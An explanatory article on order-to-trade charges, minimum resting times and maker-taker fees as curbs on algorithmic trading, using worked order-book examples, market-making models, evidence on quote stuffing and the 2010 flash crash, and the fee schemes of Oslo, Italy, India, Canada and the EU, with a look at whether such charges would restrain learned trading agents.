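# Order-to-trade charges, minimum resting times and maker-taker fees as curbs on algorithmic trading, and whether they would deter learned trading agents

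## How does an electronic exchange work, and what is a learned trading agent?

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other financial instruments by computer programs that set the timing, price or size of each order. These programs send, change and cancel orders far faster than a person could, and many of their orders never lead to a trade. Exchanges and regulators have used or proposed several curbs. An order-to-trade charge penalises a trader who sends too many orders for each trade. Under a minimum resting time, a trader cannot cancel an order until a set time has passed. A maker-taker fee charges the trader whose order trades at once and pays a rebate to the trader whose order was waiting. Most early trading programs followed rules that people wrote. A newer kind, the learned trading agent, gets its behaviour from training, sometimes on its own profits, and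 it is an open question whether the same curbs would restrain it.

### The order book

An exchange matches buyers with sellers through an order book, which lists the waiting limit orders for one instrument. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better, and it waits in the book until it trades or its sender cancels it. A market order trades at once at the best price available. Suppose the book for some share looks like this:

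| Shares buyers want | Price | Shares sellers offer |
|---:|:---:|:---|
| | $10.04 | 500 |
| | $10.03 | 300 |
| | $10.02 | 200 |
| 400 | $10.00 | |
| 300 | $9.99 | |
| 600 | $9.98 | |

The lowest asking price is $10.02 and the highest bid is $10.00, so the spread is two cents. The mid-price, halfway between them, is $10.01 and gives a rough measure of what the share is worth at that moment. Prices here move in steps of one cent, called the tick. If a buyer in a hurry sends a market order for 400 shares, they get the 200 on offer at $10.02 and pay $10.03 for the rest. The lowest asking price is then $10.03, which widens the spread to three cents.

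Suppose a trader sends a limit order to the original book, offering to buy 100 shares at $10.00. That instruction is a message, the general name for anything that enters, changes or cancels an order. Buyers of 400 shares are already waiting at the same price. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual rule that orders at the same price are filled first come, first served, so the new order goes to the back of the queue. A market order to sell 250 shares fills the orders at the front, leaving 150 shares ahead of the trader. Somebody ahead then cancels 100, leaving 50. When a market order to sell 150 shares arrives, the first 50 go to the buyers ahead, and the trader gets the other 100 at $10.00.

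That took one message and produced one trade. If the trader had cancelled the order while waiting, there would have been two messages and no trade, and a new order at the same price would have gone to the back of the queue. A good place in the queue is therefore valuable, which gives traders a reason to leave their orders alone. This reason is weaker on markets with a pro rata rule, which divides each trade among the waiting orders in proportion to their size.

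### Why market makers cancel so often

A market maker keeps orders to buy and to sell in the book and earns the difference between their prices if both trade. In the example, it might bid for 100 shares at $10.00 and offer 100 at $10.02, for a gain of $2.00. Often only one order trades. If that is the buy order, the market maker holds an inventory of 100 shares that it has not yet sold, and it loses money if the price falls.

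These one-sided trades are more likely when the price is about to move against the market maker. Suppose news arrives that makes the share worth $9.96. Whoever reacts first will sell to anyone still bidding $10.00. A market maker that has not yet moved its bid buys 100 shares and loses $4.00, as much as it earns from two complete round trips. The maker's loss on such a trade is called adverse selection. In *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, describes it as the risk of trading against better-informed counterparties. The AFM says that when this risk falls, market makers can quote narrower spreads and stay in the market during volatile periods.

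The market maker protects itself by cancelling its orders before anyone can trade against the old price. Every price move makes both of its orders out of date, and replacing them takes two messages if the exchange allows changes, or four if each order must be cancelled and resubmitted. If the price moves fifty times between one round trip and the next, even a market maker with no bad motive sends at least a hundred messages to earn its $2.00, and several times that if it quotes the same share on several exchanges.

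A review by Charles Jones of Columbia Business School found that markets nearly always became easier and cheaper to trade in when a change of rules or systems brought in more fast trading, because those who supply quotes could update them sooner. McPartland (2014) summarises the review in *Recommendations for Equitable Allocation of Trades in High Frequency Trading Environments*, a policy paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. But Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that even fast traders' waiting orders suffered adverse selection in data on 120 American stocks from 2008 and 2009.

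Trading at this pace is called high-frequency trading. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (AFM, 2023) treats it as a technique, the extremely fast processing of signals or execution of orders, and stresses that it is only one part of algorithmic trading. In its supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) counts any program that sets even one parameter of an order as an algorithm, and calls professional trading without one an exception.

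### Costs that fall on other people

A message costs its sender very little, but the exchange and every trader who follows its data feed have to process it. At busy moments this causes delays. McPartland describes how a flood of orders can clog an exchange's outgoing price feed or its incoming order lines, so that other traders act on old prices. Some traders may do this on purpose, a tactic known as quote stuffing, but an accidental flood causes the same delay. Capacity also costs money. EU rules, as ESMA sets them out, require algorithmic trading firms to show that their systems can withstand twice the message volume of the previous six months, so heavier traffic requires bigger systems.

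Economists call this an external cost, because one party causes it and others bear it. The standard remedy, which goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to everyone else. Say a message is worth 0.3 cents to its sender and costs other people 0.5 cents. Without a charge, the sender sends it, and the market as a whole is 0.2 cents worse off. A charge of 0.5 cents would stop that message but not one worth two cents to its sender. Nobody has to draw up a list of good and bad messages, because each sender compares the charge with what the message is worth to them.

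The correct charge per message is hard to set because it changes from one moment to the next. A message in a quiet minute delays nobody, but the same message in a burst may delay thousands of others. Some messages also help other traders, since a market maker that can update its quotes promptly can keep them close together. A flat fee can only reflect an average of these cases, and an error in setting it matters a good deal to the market maker above. At one cent a message, its hundred updates cost $1.00, half of the $2.00 it earns. At three cents, they cost $3.00, and it must widen its spread, update less often and accept more adverse selection, or leave.

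### What a learned agent is

A learned agent is a trading program whose behaviour comes from training on rewards or data. The form that matters most here is reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The market maker that Spooner and Savani trained illustrates the few things that an agent's builders specify.

The state is the information the agent has when it acts. Spooner and Savani's agent knew its inventory, the distance of its current orders from the mid-price, and six measures of the market, among them the spread, the latest price move, the volatility and the balance between buying and selling interest in the book. An action is something the agent can do, and this one had ten to choose from. Nine placed a pair of buy and sell orders, some close to the mid-price, some far from it and some lopsided, and the tenth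 was a market order to unload inventory. Spooner and Savani ran the agent on a reconstruction of real order books for ten stocks over eight months of 2010.

The reward is the number that training pushes up. For a trading agent one line is enough:

reward = profit − λ × inventory² − fees

Here λ (lambda) sets how heavily the reward penalizes a large position. An agent that makes $2.00 in a step, ends it holding 100 shares with λ at 0.00005, and sends six messages at five cents each receives a reward of 2.00 − 0.50 − 0.30, or 1.20. The formula includes an inventory penalty because Spooner and Savani found that using profit alone regularly made learning unstable, in part by rewarding the agent for betting on trends. Instead of the squared penalty above, their best version reduced the reward for gains on inventory and counted losses in full. It had no term for fees, so sending more messages would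 not lower the reward, and training would not teach the agent to send fewer.

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent's aim is to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward in the next step, r₂ the one after, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a dollar due a hundred steps later counts for about 37 cents. For an agent that acts a hundred times a second, that dollar is one second away.

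The agent then learns by making small corrections. In Q-learning, a common method, it stores an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows each action in each state. Suppose the estimate for some action is 1.00. The agent takes the action, collects 0.50, and lands in a state whose best available action has an estimate of 1.00. With γ at 0.9, the new estimate would be 0.50 + 0.9 × 1.00 = 1.40, and the agent moves the old one a tenth of the way there, to 1.04. It occasionally tries a random action in case it has missed a better one. After enough repetitions, the agent mostly picks the actions with the highest estimates, without anyone having given it a rule about spreads or cancellations.

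### Four kinds of trading program

From the exchange's side, orders from very different programs can look identical. The differences show when something changes, such as a new fee.

In a hand-written algorithm, people set the trading rule. AFM gives the example of one that buys if the price has risen more than 1% in the past ten seconds. If a fee makes the rule unprofitable, a programmer has to notice and rewrite it. Many such programs now contain a trained part, typically a model that forecasts the price one second ahead, but a programmer still writes the instruction to buy when the model forecasts a rise.

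An agent that has been trained and then frozen still chooses its own actions, but by a fixed rule. It will keep quoting as it learned to under the fees that applied in training until someone retrains it. An agent that keeps learning while it trades begins to adjust its estimates without retraining once the fee enters its reward. Some firms' models fall between the two, as AFM found that firms regularly updated the weights (the adjustable numbers) in their forecasting models. ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which a firm should consider testing its algorithm again, and it warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large, untested change.

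Another kind of learned trading agent is a language model, trained mainly on text, that receives prices, news and instructions in words and answers with an order. Its training may never have included a reward based on trading profit, but it could respond to a new fee without further training if its instructions described the fee.

### How far trading firms use learned models

Trading firms now commonly use forecasting models. The AFM questioned a sample of Dutch high-frequency firms in 2022 and found that 80% to 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures used machine learning. None of the firms used reinforcement learning to choose actions, though most thought it might become promising.

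Official evidence from 2026 suggests that firms are moving towards learned trading agents, but it doesn't clearly measure how far. ESMA reported in February that certain firms use reinforcement learning, deep learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human in between. It did not say how many firms do this. AFM wrote in April that market makers use self-learning models to forecast prices and order flow, but that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is "not widespread".

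ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) drew on 728 survey responses from the third quarter of 2025 and counted 836 uses of AI, of which ten were algorithmic trading and three high-frequency trading. Those figures probably understate how much specialist firms use AI for trading. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer, and only eight were Dutch. ESMA also asked each firm for no more than three main uses, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*, so a firm with several chatbots and one trading model might well have left out the trading model.

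Practitioners give a similar account to the regulators'. *AI in Trading* (2026), which the industry standards body FMSB based on discussions with its members, reports that most market-facing AI supplies forecasts to systems that trade by conventional means. It discusses two reinforcement-learning market makers that adjust their own quotes in corporate bonds, but only as an illustrative scenario. It also reports that generative AI is not understood to trade directly in wholesale markets. Retail trading may be moving faster. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reported that at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026.

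Public evidence suggests that market-making programs that set their own quotes and keep learning from their own profits still exist mostly in simulations. Exchanges' experience with message charges comes from programs that follow trading rules written by people.

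## Do floods of cancelled orders destabilise markets?

Khomyn and Putniņš (2021) report in *Algos gone wild* that traders on US stock markets cancel 97% of their orders before execution. Order-to-trade charges and minimum resting times are based on the belief that some of this activity harms the market. Maker-taker fees are a less direct response, since a maker earns the rebate only if its order stays on the market long enough to trade.

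Heavy order cancellation takes two forms. In churn, fast programs steadily cancel and replace orders as prices move. In quote stuffing, traders send and cancel very many orders in a burst. Message counts don't distinguish between the two, and outsiders can seldom see the intention behind a burst.

### How cancelled orders could do harm

The first danger is that a flood of messages delays other traders. A trader who causes the flood on purpose, a practice called quote stuffing, can ignore its own messages while its rivals have to process them all. That head start would make the practice profitable.

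Cancellation can also remove depth, the quantity waiting in the order book, just when someone needs it. A market maker willing to sell 100 shares may offer 100 on each of ten exchanges, because it can't tell where the next buyer will turn up. Screens then show 1,000 shares for sale, but once 100 trade, the market maker cancels the other 900, and a buyer who wanted 600 has to look elsewhere. According to an earlier version of Khomyn and Putniņš's paper, Van Kervel found this pattern in real markets, where trades on one exchange were followed by cancellations on competing ones.

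In spoofing, a trader places orders it intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. In *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) studied the practice with order-book data that identified individual users. They used the sudden drops in spoofing that followed announcements of legal action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. They found that spoofing made prices more volatile and less accurate and made trading more expensive. This is better evidence of cause than most studies of cancelled orders offer, but it concerns deception, which may take only a few orders.

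The remaining cost is the capacity needed to handle the data. Khomyn and Putniņš note that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) received four to five terabytes of data a day in 2013. Regulators have to search such records for misconduct. This expense can be large even in a stable market.

### Evidence on quote stuffing

In *Quote Stuffing*, Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness (2016) looked for sudden spikes in quoting activity across US exchanges. They found at least one spike in more than 74% of listed securities during 2010. During these spikes, traders sent and cancelled far more orders than usual, and the orders were smaller and shorter-lived. The affected stocks became harder and more expensive to trade, and their prices became more volatile over short periods.

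The 74% figure includes cases with only one episode in a year, so bursts were widespread but not necessarily frequent. The link between bursts and worse trading conditions may also not be causal. News can make prices jump, which leads market makers to widen their spreads and rush to replace their orders. The news would then cause both the worse conditions and the burst of messages.

Gai, Yao and Ye looked for evidence of a motive. NASDAQ sends out data in several channels, each covering a group of stocks, so a flood of messages in one stock could delay news about the others in its channel. They tested whether message flows within a channel moved together and took the result as evidence of quote stuffing. A critic had argued earlier that routine software bugs can produce patterns that look malicious, and replied in the blog post *Know Thy Model* that there was still no evidence of the practice.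 In an interview with the Illinois News Bureau, Ye called fast trading "neither good nor evil", but described the race to save fractions of a millisecond as a contest in which a trader gains only by being faster than the others. On that view, much of the spending on speed is wasted even if nobody stuffs quotes.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The "flash crash" did more than any other event to bring quote stuffing to public attention. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss in the next fifteen. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

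Nanex, a market-data company, blamed the May flash crash on a deliberate attempt to overwhelm the market's systems with quotes, according to the trade-press article *HFT quote bombardment blamed for flash crash in May*. elEconomista reported that in July an advisory committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, raised concerns about this practice, known as quote stuffing.

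In their final report, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, published on 30 September, the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC concluded that a large automated sale of futures on the S&P 500 share index triggered that day's disruption. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) described markets already unsettled by bad economic news from Europe, with sellers struggling to find buyers. One institution's program then sold 75,000 contracts, worth over $4 billion, and the disruption spread to other markets within minutes.

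According to ForexLive's (2010) summary of the staffs' account, deliberate attempts to overwhelm exchanges with orders played no role. Most of the unusual quoting activity was the withdrawal of quotes. The staffs found no evidence that data delays had led to the price falls, because most high-frequency firms used private feeds. They found that automated firms had made the selling worse by trading with one another.

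Withdrawing a quote is also a cancellation, but it takes very few messages. A market maker with a buy order and a sell order on each of ten exchanges can leave the market with twenty cancellations. Market makers normally send new orders straight afterwards, but in the crash many did not. The inquiry therefore blamed cancellations in the sense that firms withdrew their quotes, but it rejected the theory that a flood of cancelled orders had caused the crash.

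Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the order book for the same futures millisecond by millisecond. They compared the afternoon of the crash with that of 9 August 2011, the day with the highest message volume the exchange had recorded. Message rates on the two afternoons were not dramatically different, and the most prominent spike came in 2011, when prices followed a similar path but did not collapse. One comparison can't rule out that message traffic contributed to the crash, but it does show that a market could handle at least as much traffic without crashing.

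Aldrich and colleagues also tested whether false signals could have caused the crash. The US government had accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by spoofing. His sell orders sat well away from the best price, and the researchers found little or no relation between imbalances at that depth of the order book and later price moves. They concluded that his orders were probably not a cause.

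Aldrich and colleagues' data leave more room for the possibility that reporting delays contributed to the crash. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund reached the public feed later and later, starting at about the time the crash began. Once the lag reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. But the futures exchange had also just paused trading for five seconds, and others credit that pause with the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues could not tell whether stale reports had frightened traders away or whether frantic trading had merely slowed the reporting. Even if the delays contributed to the crash, they are not evidence that cancelled orders did, because the late reports were of trades.

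### Why an honest market maker has a high ratio

Khomyn and Putniņš approached the question from the other side and asked how many messages ordinary market making should produce. Their model has one market maker, who can pay to follow signals such as the price of an index fund. Some changes in a signal are relevant, meaning that they make the market maker want to move its quotes. If it isn't following the signal, it suffers adverse selection on the next market order. The model's market maker follows a signal when

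t × u / (u + t) × k > s × c

where t is the number of market orders per minute, u the number of relevant changes, k the loss on each trade at an out-of-date price, s the number of all changes in the signal, and c the cost of processing one of them.

Suppose a signal changes 60 times a minute and one change in ten is relevant, so u is 6. Two market orders arrive each minute. If the market maker ignores the signal, three in four of those orders (6 divided by 8) will meet an out-of-date quote. Each of these orders costs the market maker 4 cents, for an average of 6 cents a minute. Processing all 60 changes at 0.05 cents each costs 3 cents, so following the signal is cheaper.

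After every relevant change and every trade, the market maker revises both its buy order and its sell order, on every exchange where it quotes. With N exchanges, the order-to-trade ratio, here counting every message, is

ratio = 2N × (u + t) / t

The starting case gives 16 messages for two trades, a ratio of 8. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Messages a minute | Trades a minute | Ratio |
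|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| One exchange, one signal | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Ten exchanges | 160 | 2 | 80 |
| Relevant news twice as often | 28 | 2 | 14 |
| A second signal, with four relevant changes a minute | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| Six trades a minute | 24 | 6 | 4 |

Splitting the market across ten exchanges multiplies the messages by ten but does not change the total number of trades. In a volatile market, relevant news arrives more often and each out-of-date quote loses more, so the market maker has more reason to watch closely. Cheaper computing lowers c, which makes a second or third signal worth following. More trading reduces the number of messages per trade, as long as the market maker follows the same signals, because each news-driven update is spread over more trades.

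In the model, a charge could also backfire. In the starting case, following the signal takes 12 messages a minute and earns the market maker a net 3 cents, so a fee above a quarter of a cent per message would wipe out the gain. The market maker would then stop updating on news, its order-to-trade ratio would fall from 8 to 2, and three-quarters of its trades would be at out-of-date prices. With ten exchanges, a fee of a fortieth of a cent would have the same effect, unless the market maker quoted on fewer of them. Khomyn and Putniņš expect market makers to recover such losses by widening spreads or offering fewer shares.

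The model leaves out congestion, so messages in it never delay anyone. It can show that traders can produce a high ratio without a bad motive, but not that their messages are harmless to other traders.

### Do real ratios fit the model?

Khomyn and Putniņš tested these predictions on 241 US stocks a year from 1998 to 2018 and on a sample of exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and usually track an index. The average order-to-trade ratio was about 17 for stocks and 349 for funds. A fund's market maker has unusually good signals, such as index futures and the prices of the shares the fund holds.

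As expected, the ratio rose with fragmentation, by about 8% for each additional exchange. Beyond four exchanges it rose more slowly than the model predicted, probably because market makers quote on several exchanges but not on all. Small exchanges had the highest ratios because they receive many of the same updates as large exchanges but few of the trades. The ratio averaged 41 on the NYSE, which had 41% of the trading, and 158 on NASDAQ's Philadelphia exchange, which had less than 1%.

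Ratios were much lower where trading was heavier, as predicted. They were higher for higher-priced shares. News that changes a share's value by 0.03% moves a $50 share by 1.5 cents, enough to justify a new quote when the tick is one cent, but it moves a $5 share by only 0.15 cents. Stocks whose own prices moved more also had higher ratios, but among stocks alone, most versions of the test found no clear link between ratios and market-wide volatility.

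Ratios also rose with processor speeds, but so much else changed over those twenty years that the link is weak evidence of cause. In January 2002 the NYSE began to show traders its order book, while NASDAQ made no such change. Comparing the two gives a cleaner test of whether better information leads to more updating. The estimates imply that ratios rose roughly 30% to 50% more for a stock traded entirely on the NYSE than for one traded entirely elsewhere.

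Khomyn and Putniņš then used the model to judge whether actual ratios were too high. For 715 stock-days (one stock on one day) in November 2018, they calculated a benchmark, the ratio they would expect from a market maker following a single signal, and adjusted it for differences between stocks. The actual ratio averaged 18, compared with 34 for the benchmark, and exceeded the benchmark on 17% of stock-days. They concluded that ratios were usually consistent with market making, but that occasional spikes might indicate illegitimate trading.

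They call the benchmark conservative because real market makers follow many signals, which would justify higher ratios. Two other choices tend to lower the 17% figure. The benchmark assumes the market maker quotes on every exchange where the stock trades, which their own results suggest is too many. The actual ratios count only changes at the best prices, so they miss orders sent and cancelled deeper in the book. The days in the 17% are best treated as days to investigate, and there could be too many or too few of them.

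### What a high ratio can and cannot show

An unexpected jump in the ratio is a good reason to look at who sent the messages, but the ratio can't show why they sent so many for each trade. Rosu, Sojli and Tham (2020) reach a similar view with a different model, in which market makers watch the market more closely in neglected stocks that are hard to understand, which raises the ratio.

The order-to-trade ratio also doesn't reliably identify fast traders, though regulators and exchanges have used it for that. In the earlier version of their paper, Khomyn and Putniņš cite work by Yao and Ye showing that stocks tended to have lower ratios when high-frequency traders supplied more of the quotes. Where the tick is large, fast traders get to the front of the queue and then have good reason to keep their orders in place.

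Daily averages can also hide the bursts that worry regulators most. In a stock with 5,000 trades a day, a burst of 5,000 messages within two seconds raises that day's ratio of messages to trades by only one.

A low ratio is no more reassuring. These invented examples assume that each market order produces one trade.

| What a trader does | Messages | Trades | Ratio |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sends 100 market orders to sell into a falling market | 100 | 100 | 1 |
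| Leaves 50 stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls far enough | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Buys and resells the same futures 100 times with market orders | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Spoofs five times, each with one false order and one real trade | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Makes a market all morning, then cancels its last two orders and leaves | 1,002 | 50 | 20 |
| Quotes on ten exchanges for one minute, as in the model above | 160 | 2 | 80 |

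A charge that began at a ratio of 25 would fall only on the last of these traders. It would do so whether people wrote the trading rules or a program learned them, because the charge depends only on the counts. The behaviour in the first row becomes dangerous when many programs do it at once, even though no single program stands out.

Several of these patterns came up in the inquiry into the 2010 crash. The final findings centred on one huge sale, vanishing quotes and automated firms trading with each other, and the preliminary report had listed market orders and stop-loss orders among its lines of investigation, according to Compliance Week. Charles Jones's review, *What do we know about high frequency trading*, notes that similar crashes also happened in manual markets, including some where market makers had a duty to keep trading.

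## How is an order-to-trade charge calculated, and who uses one?

An order-to-trade charge gives each trader a free allowance of orders for every trade and bills them for the rest. Suppose a trader sends O orders and makes T trades, and the exchange permits R orders per trade and charges f for each order above that. Then

charge = f × max(0, O − R × T)

where "max" means the charge never falls below zero. Take a trader who sends 100,000 orders and makes 1,000 trades under a permitted ratio of 70 and a fee of 0.05. The allowance is 70 × 1,000, or 70,000 orders. That leaves 30,000 excess orders and a charge of 1,500.

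This trader could save 0.05 by sending one order fewer. It would save 3.50 if one more of its existing orders led to a trade, because each trade adds 70 orders to the allowance. It therefore has a reason to trade just to raise its allowance. A trader with a ratio of 40 has neither incentive, and its next message is free however much it delays others. The charge is therefore a rough version of Pigou's remedy, which would put a price on every message.

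There are other ways to make messages costly or scarce. Here is how each would treat the same trader.

| Measure | Rule | Result for this trader | Effect of one more trade |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Order-to-trade charge | Pay f for each order above R × T | Pays 1,500 | Saves 3.50 |
| Flat message fee | Pay f for every order | Pays 5,000 | None |
| Hard limit | Send no more than R × T orders | Must stop at 70,000 orders | Allows 70 more orders |
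| Tax on cancelled orders | Pay a percentage of the value of quick cancellations above a set share | Depends on the size and speed of its cancellations | At most one cancellation fewer |

A flat fee of 0.015 per message would raise the same 1,500 from this trader. It would give the trader less reason to avoid sending another message than a charge of 0.05 would, but traders below the threshold would pay it too. A hard limit is riskier because, if the exchange enforced it during the day and counted cancellations, a market maker that had used up its allowance could not withdraw an out-of-date quote. The exchange would need to let cancellations through.

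### What counts as an order, and over what period

In 2012, while several exchanges were drawing up schemes, the UK Government Office for Science's *Order to trade ratios and their impact on Italian stock market quality* set out the choices. It noted that the idea had suspiciously wide support because its supporters wanted different things. Regulators hoped to curb manipulation and a wasteful race for speed. Some exchanges and high-frequency firms mainly wanted to stop badly written programs from using up bandwidth, and Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, talked of limiting "stupid algos".

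These aims call for different ways of counting messages. A message uses about the same capacity whatever the order's price or duration, so an exchange worried about bandwidth should count every message. An exchange that wants to keep its market makers will exempt the types of order they send most.

The period over which orders and trades are counted matters as much as the ratio. Suppose the trader in the worked case has its 100,000-order day once a month, and on the other 20 trading days sends 20,000 orders and makes 1,000 trades a day. If the charge is calculated daily, the trader pays 1,500 for the busy day. If it is calculated monthly, the trader pays nothing, because its 500,000 orders are well within the allowance of 1,470,000. Combining different shares has the same effect as combining days, since trades in a busy share can offset cancellations in a quiet one.

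Charges based on the same order-to-trade ratio can work very differently. In 2012, Nasdaq and Direct Edge, a rival American exchange operator, both proposed a ratio of 100 orders per trade. Direct Edge planned to count every entry, change and cancellation over a month, and to cut the rebate it paid to makers with high ratios. Nasdaq planned a daily fee only for firms that sent more than a million orders a day. It would have weighted waiting orders by their distance from the best price in the national market, so a quote at that price would not have counted.

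### The main schemes

The table sets out the rules of seven schemes, including two taxes and Canada's message fee, which has no permitted ratio.

| Scheme | Free allowance | Charge beyond it | Calculated for | Main exemptions |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Oslo Stock Exchange, from September 2012 | 70 orders per executed order | 0.05 kroner per order | Each trader, monthly | Orders unchanged for more than a second; changes that improve price or volume |
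| Borsa Italiana, from April 2012 | 100 orders per trade; 40 in thinly traded shares | €0.01 to €0.025 per order, up to €1,000 a day | Each member across the main share market, daily | None for market making, but only new orders count |
| India, as revised in April 2026 | 50 algorithmic orders per trade | 2 to 25 paise per order | Each member, daily | Orders near the last price; designated market makers |
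| Canada, from 2012 | No ratio | A fee on messages as well as trades | Each dealer, monthly | No ratio to exempt orders from |
| European Union, 2017 regulation | Each trading venue decides | Each trading venue decides | Each member in each instrument, at least every session | Cancellations after auctions, lost connections or emergency shutdowns |
| French tax, from August 2012 | Cancellations and changes up to 80% of orders | 0.01% of order value | Firms operating in France, daily | Market making; orders that last half a second |
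| Italian tax, from March 2013 | Cancellations and changes up to 60% of orders | 0.04% of order value; 0.02% before 2026 | Each trader in each instrument, daily | Market making; orders that last more than half a second |

**Oslo.** The worked case above uses Oslo's ratio and fee, so the trader would owe 1,500 Norwegian kroner. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, explain that the exchange wanted traders to consider the burden their messages placed on others, without driving away those who supplied useful quotes. It therefore counted mainly orders that a trader cancelled, or made less attractive, within a second. It excluded orders that must trade immediately or lapse.

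When a market maker raises both of its quotes by a cent after good news, the higher bid is exempt because it gives sellers a better price. The higher offer gives buyers a worse price, so it counts if the old offer had been in the book for less than a second. At most half of the market maker's updates therefore count, and none do in quiet periods, when quotes stay unchanged for longer than a second.

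The exchange counts an order that trades in several pieces as one executed order, so a trader does not gain 70 free orders from each piece. It does not count an order as executed if it trades for less than 500 kroner in total. At a share price of 50 kroner, a trader therefore has to buy or sell at least ten shares to earn the allowance.

Borsa Italiana, the Milan exchange, reportedly introduced its charge after its regulators prompted it to. According to the Government Office for Science, the exchange added up each member's orders and trades across more than 250 shares. The fee rose from one cent per order to two cents at five times the permitted ratio and to two and a half cents at ten times.

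The daily cap of €1,000 undoes much of this, because a large member can reach it before the higher rates apply. A member with 1,000 trades gets 100,000 free orders. At one cent each, another 100,000 orders bring it to the cap, when its ratio is only 200. Further orders that day are free, however many it sends. A firm with few trades reaches the higher rates before the cap, but it too can't pay more than €1,000 in a day.

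**India.** The penalty rises steeply, and it has no such cap. It applies only to algorithmic orders, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, has required exchanges to discourage high ratios since 2012. SEBI (2020) let them add further steps for ratios up to and beyond 2,000. The schedule in NSE's *High Order to Trade Ratio (OTR)* (2020), a circular from the National Stock Exchange of India, works like income tax brackets. For a member with 1,000 trades and a ratio of 1,000, it gives:

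| Part of the ratio | Orders in this part | Penalty per order | Penalty |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 50 | 50,000 | None | None |
| 50 to 250 | 200,000 | 2 paise | 4,000 rupees |
| 250 to 500 | 250,000 | 10 paise | 25,000 rupees |
| 500 to 1,000 | 500,000 | 15 paise | 75,000 rupees |

The total is 104,000 rupees for one day. A member with the same number of trades and a ratio of 100 would pay 1,000 rupees, so ten times as many orders cost about a hundred times as much. The rate is 20 paise above a ratio of 1,000 and 25 paise from 2,000.

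Repeat offenders also lose trading time. A member that reaches a ratio of 2,000 on three days out of thirty cannot place orders for the first 15 minutes of the next trading day, although in derivatives it can still enter orders that reduce its risk. A member penalised on more than ten days out of thirty cannot trade on its own account for the first hour. These bans apply on all Indian exchanges and may matter more than the fee to a firm that earns its money in the busy first hour.

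India's main exemption depends on price, unlike Oslo's, which depends on time. Under the 2020 rules, orders within 0.75% of the last traded price did not count. That band is reasonable for shares but narrow for options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price later. A small move in a share's price can change the price of an option on it by 10% or more. Business Standard's *Sebi eases order-to-trade ratio framework for algorithmic trading* (2026) reported that traders had complained of frequent penalties, particularly in options.

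In February 2026, SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) widened the band for share options to 40% of the last traded price or 20 rupees, whichever is higher, with effect from 6 April. For an option that last traded at 100 rupees, the exempt range went from 99.25–100.75 rupees to 60–140 rupees, and for one at 10 rupees, every order up to 30 rupees is now exempt. The circular also exempted algorithmic orders that designated market makers place for market making in both shares and derivatives. An April notice to members, Metropolitan Stock Exchange of India's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026), confirmed that the penalty rates and the 0.75% band for shares and futures were unchanged.

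For options, the penalty now falls almost entirely on orders far from the last price. This spares honest market makers, but the exchanges SEBI regulates no longer count bursts of messages close to the last price, which take up as much capacity as bursts further away.

**Canada.** Dealers pay the industry's regulator for market surveillance. Until 2012 the fee depended on how many trades they made, and since then it has also depended on how many messages they send. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, it was unclear at first how the regulator would calculate the fee, so dealers did not know what they would owe at the end of the month. Pigou's argument requires traders to weigh a message's value against its cost, which they can't do if they learn the cost only afterwards.

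The present regulator, the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), still lists separate monthly fees for messages and trades. CIRO is a non-profit body, and its *Fee Models* describes the fees as a way to recover its costs, so deterrence is a side effect of how it divides those costs. Mondaq's *CIRO's Proposed Integrated Fee Model* describes a plan, which CIRO put out for comment in April 2024, to end market makers' discount on the trade fee. India, by contrast, has moved towards treating market makers more generously.

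Jørgensen and colleagues think differences in design help explain why spreads widened after the changes in Italy and Canada but not in Oslo.

### The European Union's required limit

MiFID II, the main EU directive on financial markets, requires trading venues to be able to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. During negotiations over the directive in 2012, a European Parliament committee suggested a fee for anyone above 250 orders per trade. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/566* (2017), do not include a fee. They standardise how the ratio is calculated and let each venue choose its own maximum.

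A venue must calculate two ratios for every member in every instrument, at least at the end of each trading session:

ratio by number = (number of orders ÷ number of transactions) − 1

ratio by volume = (volume of orders ÷ volume of transactions) − 1

Subtracting one leaves only the unexecuted part, so a trader whose orders all trade in full scores zero. A member breaches the limit if either ratio exceeds the venue's maximum.

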